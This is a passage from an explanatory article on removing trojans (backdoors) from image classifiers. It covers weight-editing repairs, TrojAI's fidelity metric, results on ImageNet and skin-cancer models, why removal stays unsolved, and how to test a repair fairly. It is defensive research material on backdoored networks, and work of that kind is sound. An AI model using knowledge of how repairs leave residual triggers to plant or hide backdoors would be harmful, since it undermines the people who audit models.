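W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ,

where Λ is the correction and C summarises the keys that the layer has received. As a simple example, suppose a layer has one output, which counts towards "cicada", and its weights are (3, 5). An insect has the key (1, 0) and produces 3, while a fork has the key (0, 1) and produces 5. If the output for a fork should be 0, and C is ignored, the edit adds −5 × (0, 1), making the weights (3, 0). The fork no longer counts towards "cicada", but the insect still does. In a real network the keys overlap, and C⁻¹ reduces the effect of the edit on other keys.

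Earlier methods usually edited the last convolutional layer. Yang and colleagues instead estimate which layer contributes most to the difference between the network's predictions for the two pictures, and edit that layer. They repeat this until the difference is small enough or the network has lost too much accuracy.

On an ImageNet network, a repair using only one pair of pictures cut a trojan's success rate from 87.2% to 1.6% and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. With 20 cleaned pictures, the repair cut the success rate to 0.1% and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. Ordinary fine-tuning with the same number of cleaned pictures left the success rate at 21.9%.

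The method also worked on a skin-cancer classifier that had learned to associate coloured patches with harmless lesions. Before the repair, the classifier was right on 87.5% of pictures with patches and 61.5% of clean ones. After a repair with ten cleaned pictures, it was right on 62.5% and 61.0%. The repair removed the false advantage of the patches but did not make the classifier better at recognising lesions. A developer who tested only pictures with patches would see accuracy fall by 25 points and conclude that the repair had made the classifier worse.

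### Why is removing a trojan still unsolved?

Yang and colleagues knew the trigger and could supply pictures of it. In TrojAI's mitigation tests, software had to repair a network without being told whether it contained a trojan. The evaluators then tested the result on clean and triggered pictures that they had held back, and calculated

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × B₁/B₀,

where A is the trojan's success rate and B is the accuracy on clean pictures, before (0) and after (1) the repair. If a repair cuts the success rate from 90% to 9% and accuracy from 80% to 76%, the fidelity is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Because the formula multiplies the two parts, a repair that destroys the network scores close to zero even if it also destroys the trojan.

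One tool corrects a picture's activations if necessary after comparing them with those of 300 reference pictures. It reduced the success rate of trojans in image classifiers to 7% and kept accuracy on clean pictures at 96%. Reese and colleagues give its fidelity as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another. Simply pruning weights resulted in a trojan success rate of 24%, an accuracy of 71% and a fidelity of 0.52.

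However, the better tool runs alongside the network without repairing its weights, so anyone who copies the network without the tool also copies a working trojan. The tool had also learned from 288 similar networks, half of them trojaned. In a separate test, switching to reference pictures from a different kind of data raised the trojans' success rate from 17.8% to 29.0%.

Other teams did change the weights. One method, SEAM, retrains the network on random labels to erase both the trojan and the network's ability to do its task, then restores that ability by training on a small set of correctly labeled examples. But Reese and colleagues say that most existing repairs rely on rules of thumb, which an attacker who knows about them can often get around. They conclude that nobody can yet remove a trojan, preserve normal performance and be certain that no weakness remains.

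A repair can pass a test on the known trigger and still leave such a weakness for several reasons. The investigator may have repaired the wrong pattern, because reconstructed triggers often differ from the ones attackers planted. The network may contain other trojans; Casper and colleagues planted 16 in one network. The repair may also have reduced the trigger's effect without removing it. Suppose the label changes once forks add more than 3 to the "cicada" score. If the repair cuts each fork's contribution from 5 to 2, one fork no longer changes the label, but two forks still do because together they add 4.

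### What should a fair test of a repair include?

The test pictures should be new, and some should come from a different source, as in Gao and colleagues' test with Google Images. Nobody should have used them to choose the repair's settings. The test also needs enough pictures. If none of 30 pictures with pasted forks is labeled "cicada", the trojan could still work almost 10% of the time, but if none of 300 is, its success rate is probably below 1%.

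Tests of a repair should also vary the trigger. Yang and colleagues planted a trigger at several positions and repaired the network using one picture with the trigger at the bottom right. The attack's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 6.4% at that position and to between 9.0% and 9.5% at three others. This is encouraging, but the trigger itself was the same each time. For the fork trojan, a tester should try larger forks, several forks at once, and related objects such as spoons and knives.

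Covering part of any picture can change the label a classifier gives it, so the tester can use a clean model to measure how many of the remaining mistakes are ordinary ones. Applying the same repair to the clean model also shows how much harm the repair does when there is no trojan to remove. For a spurious feature, the tester needs pictures of every class with and without the feature, because average accuracy can hide a failure in a small group.

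The test should include pictures of real cicadas and of other things the network may recognize less well after the repair. Comparing the repaired network with a second copy, fine-tuned on the same number of ordinary pictures, would show whether the special repair was worth the effort.

Finally, someone who doesn't know what the developer repaired should search the network again with several tools. In the network with the fork trojan, even a perfect repair of the "cicada" fault could leave the network still labeling spoons as "lawn mower".
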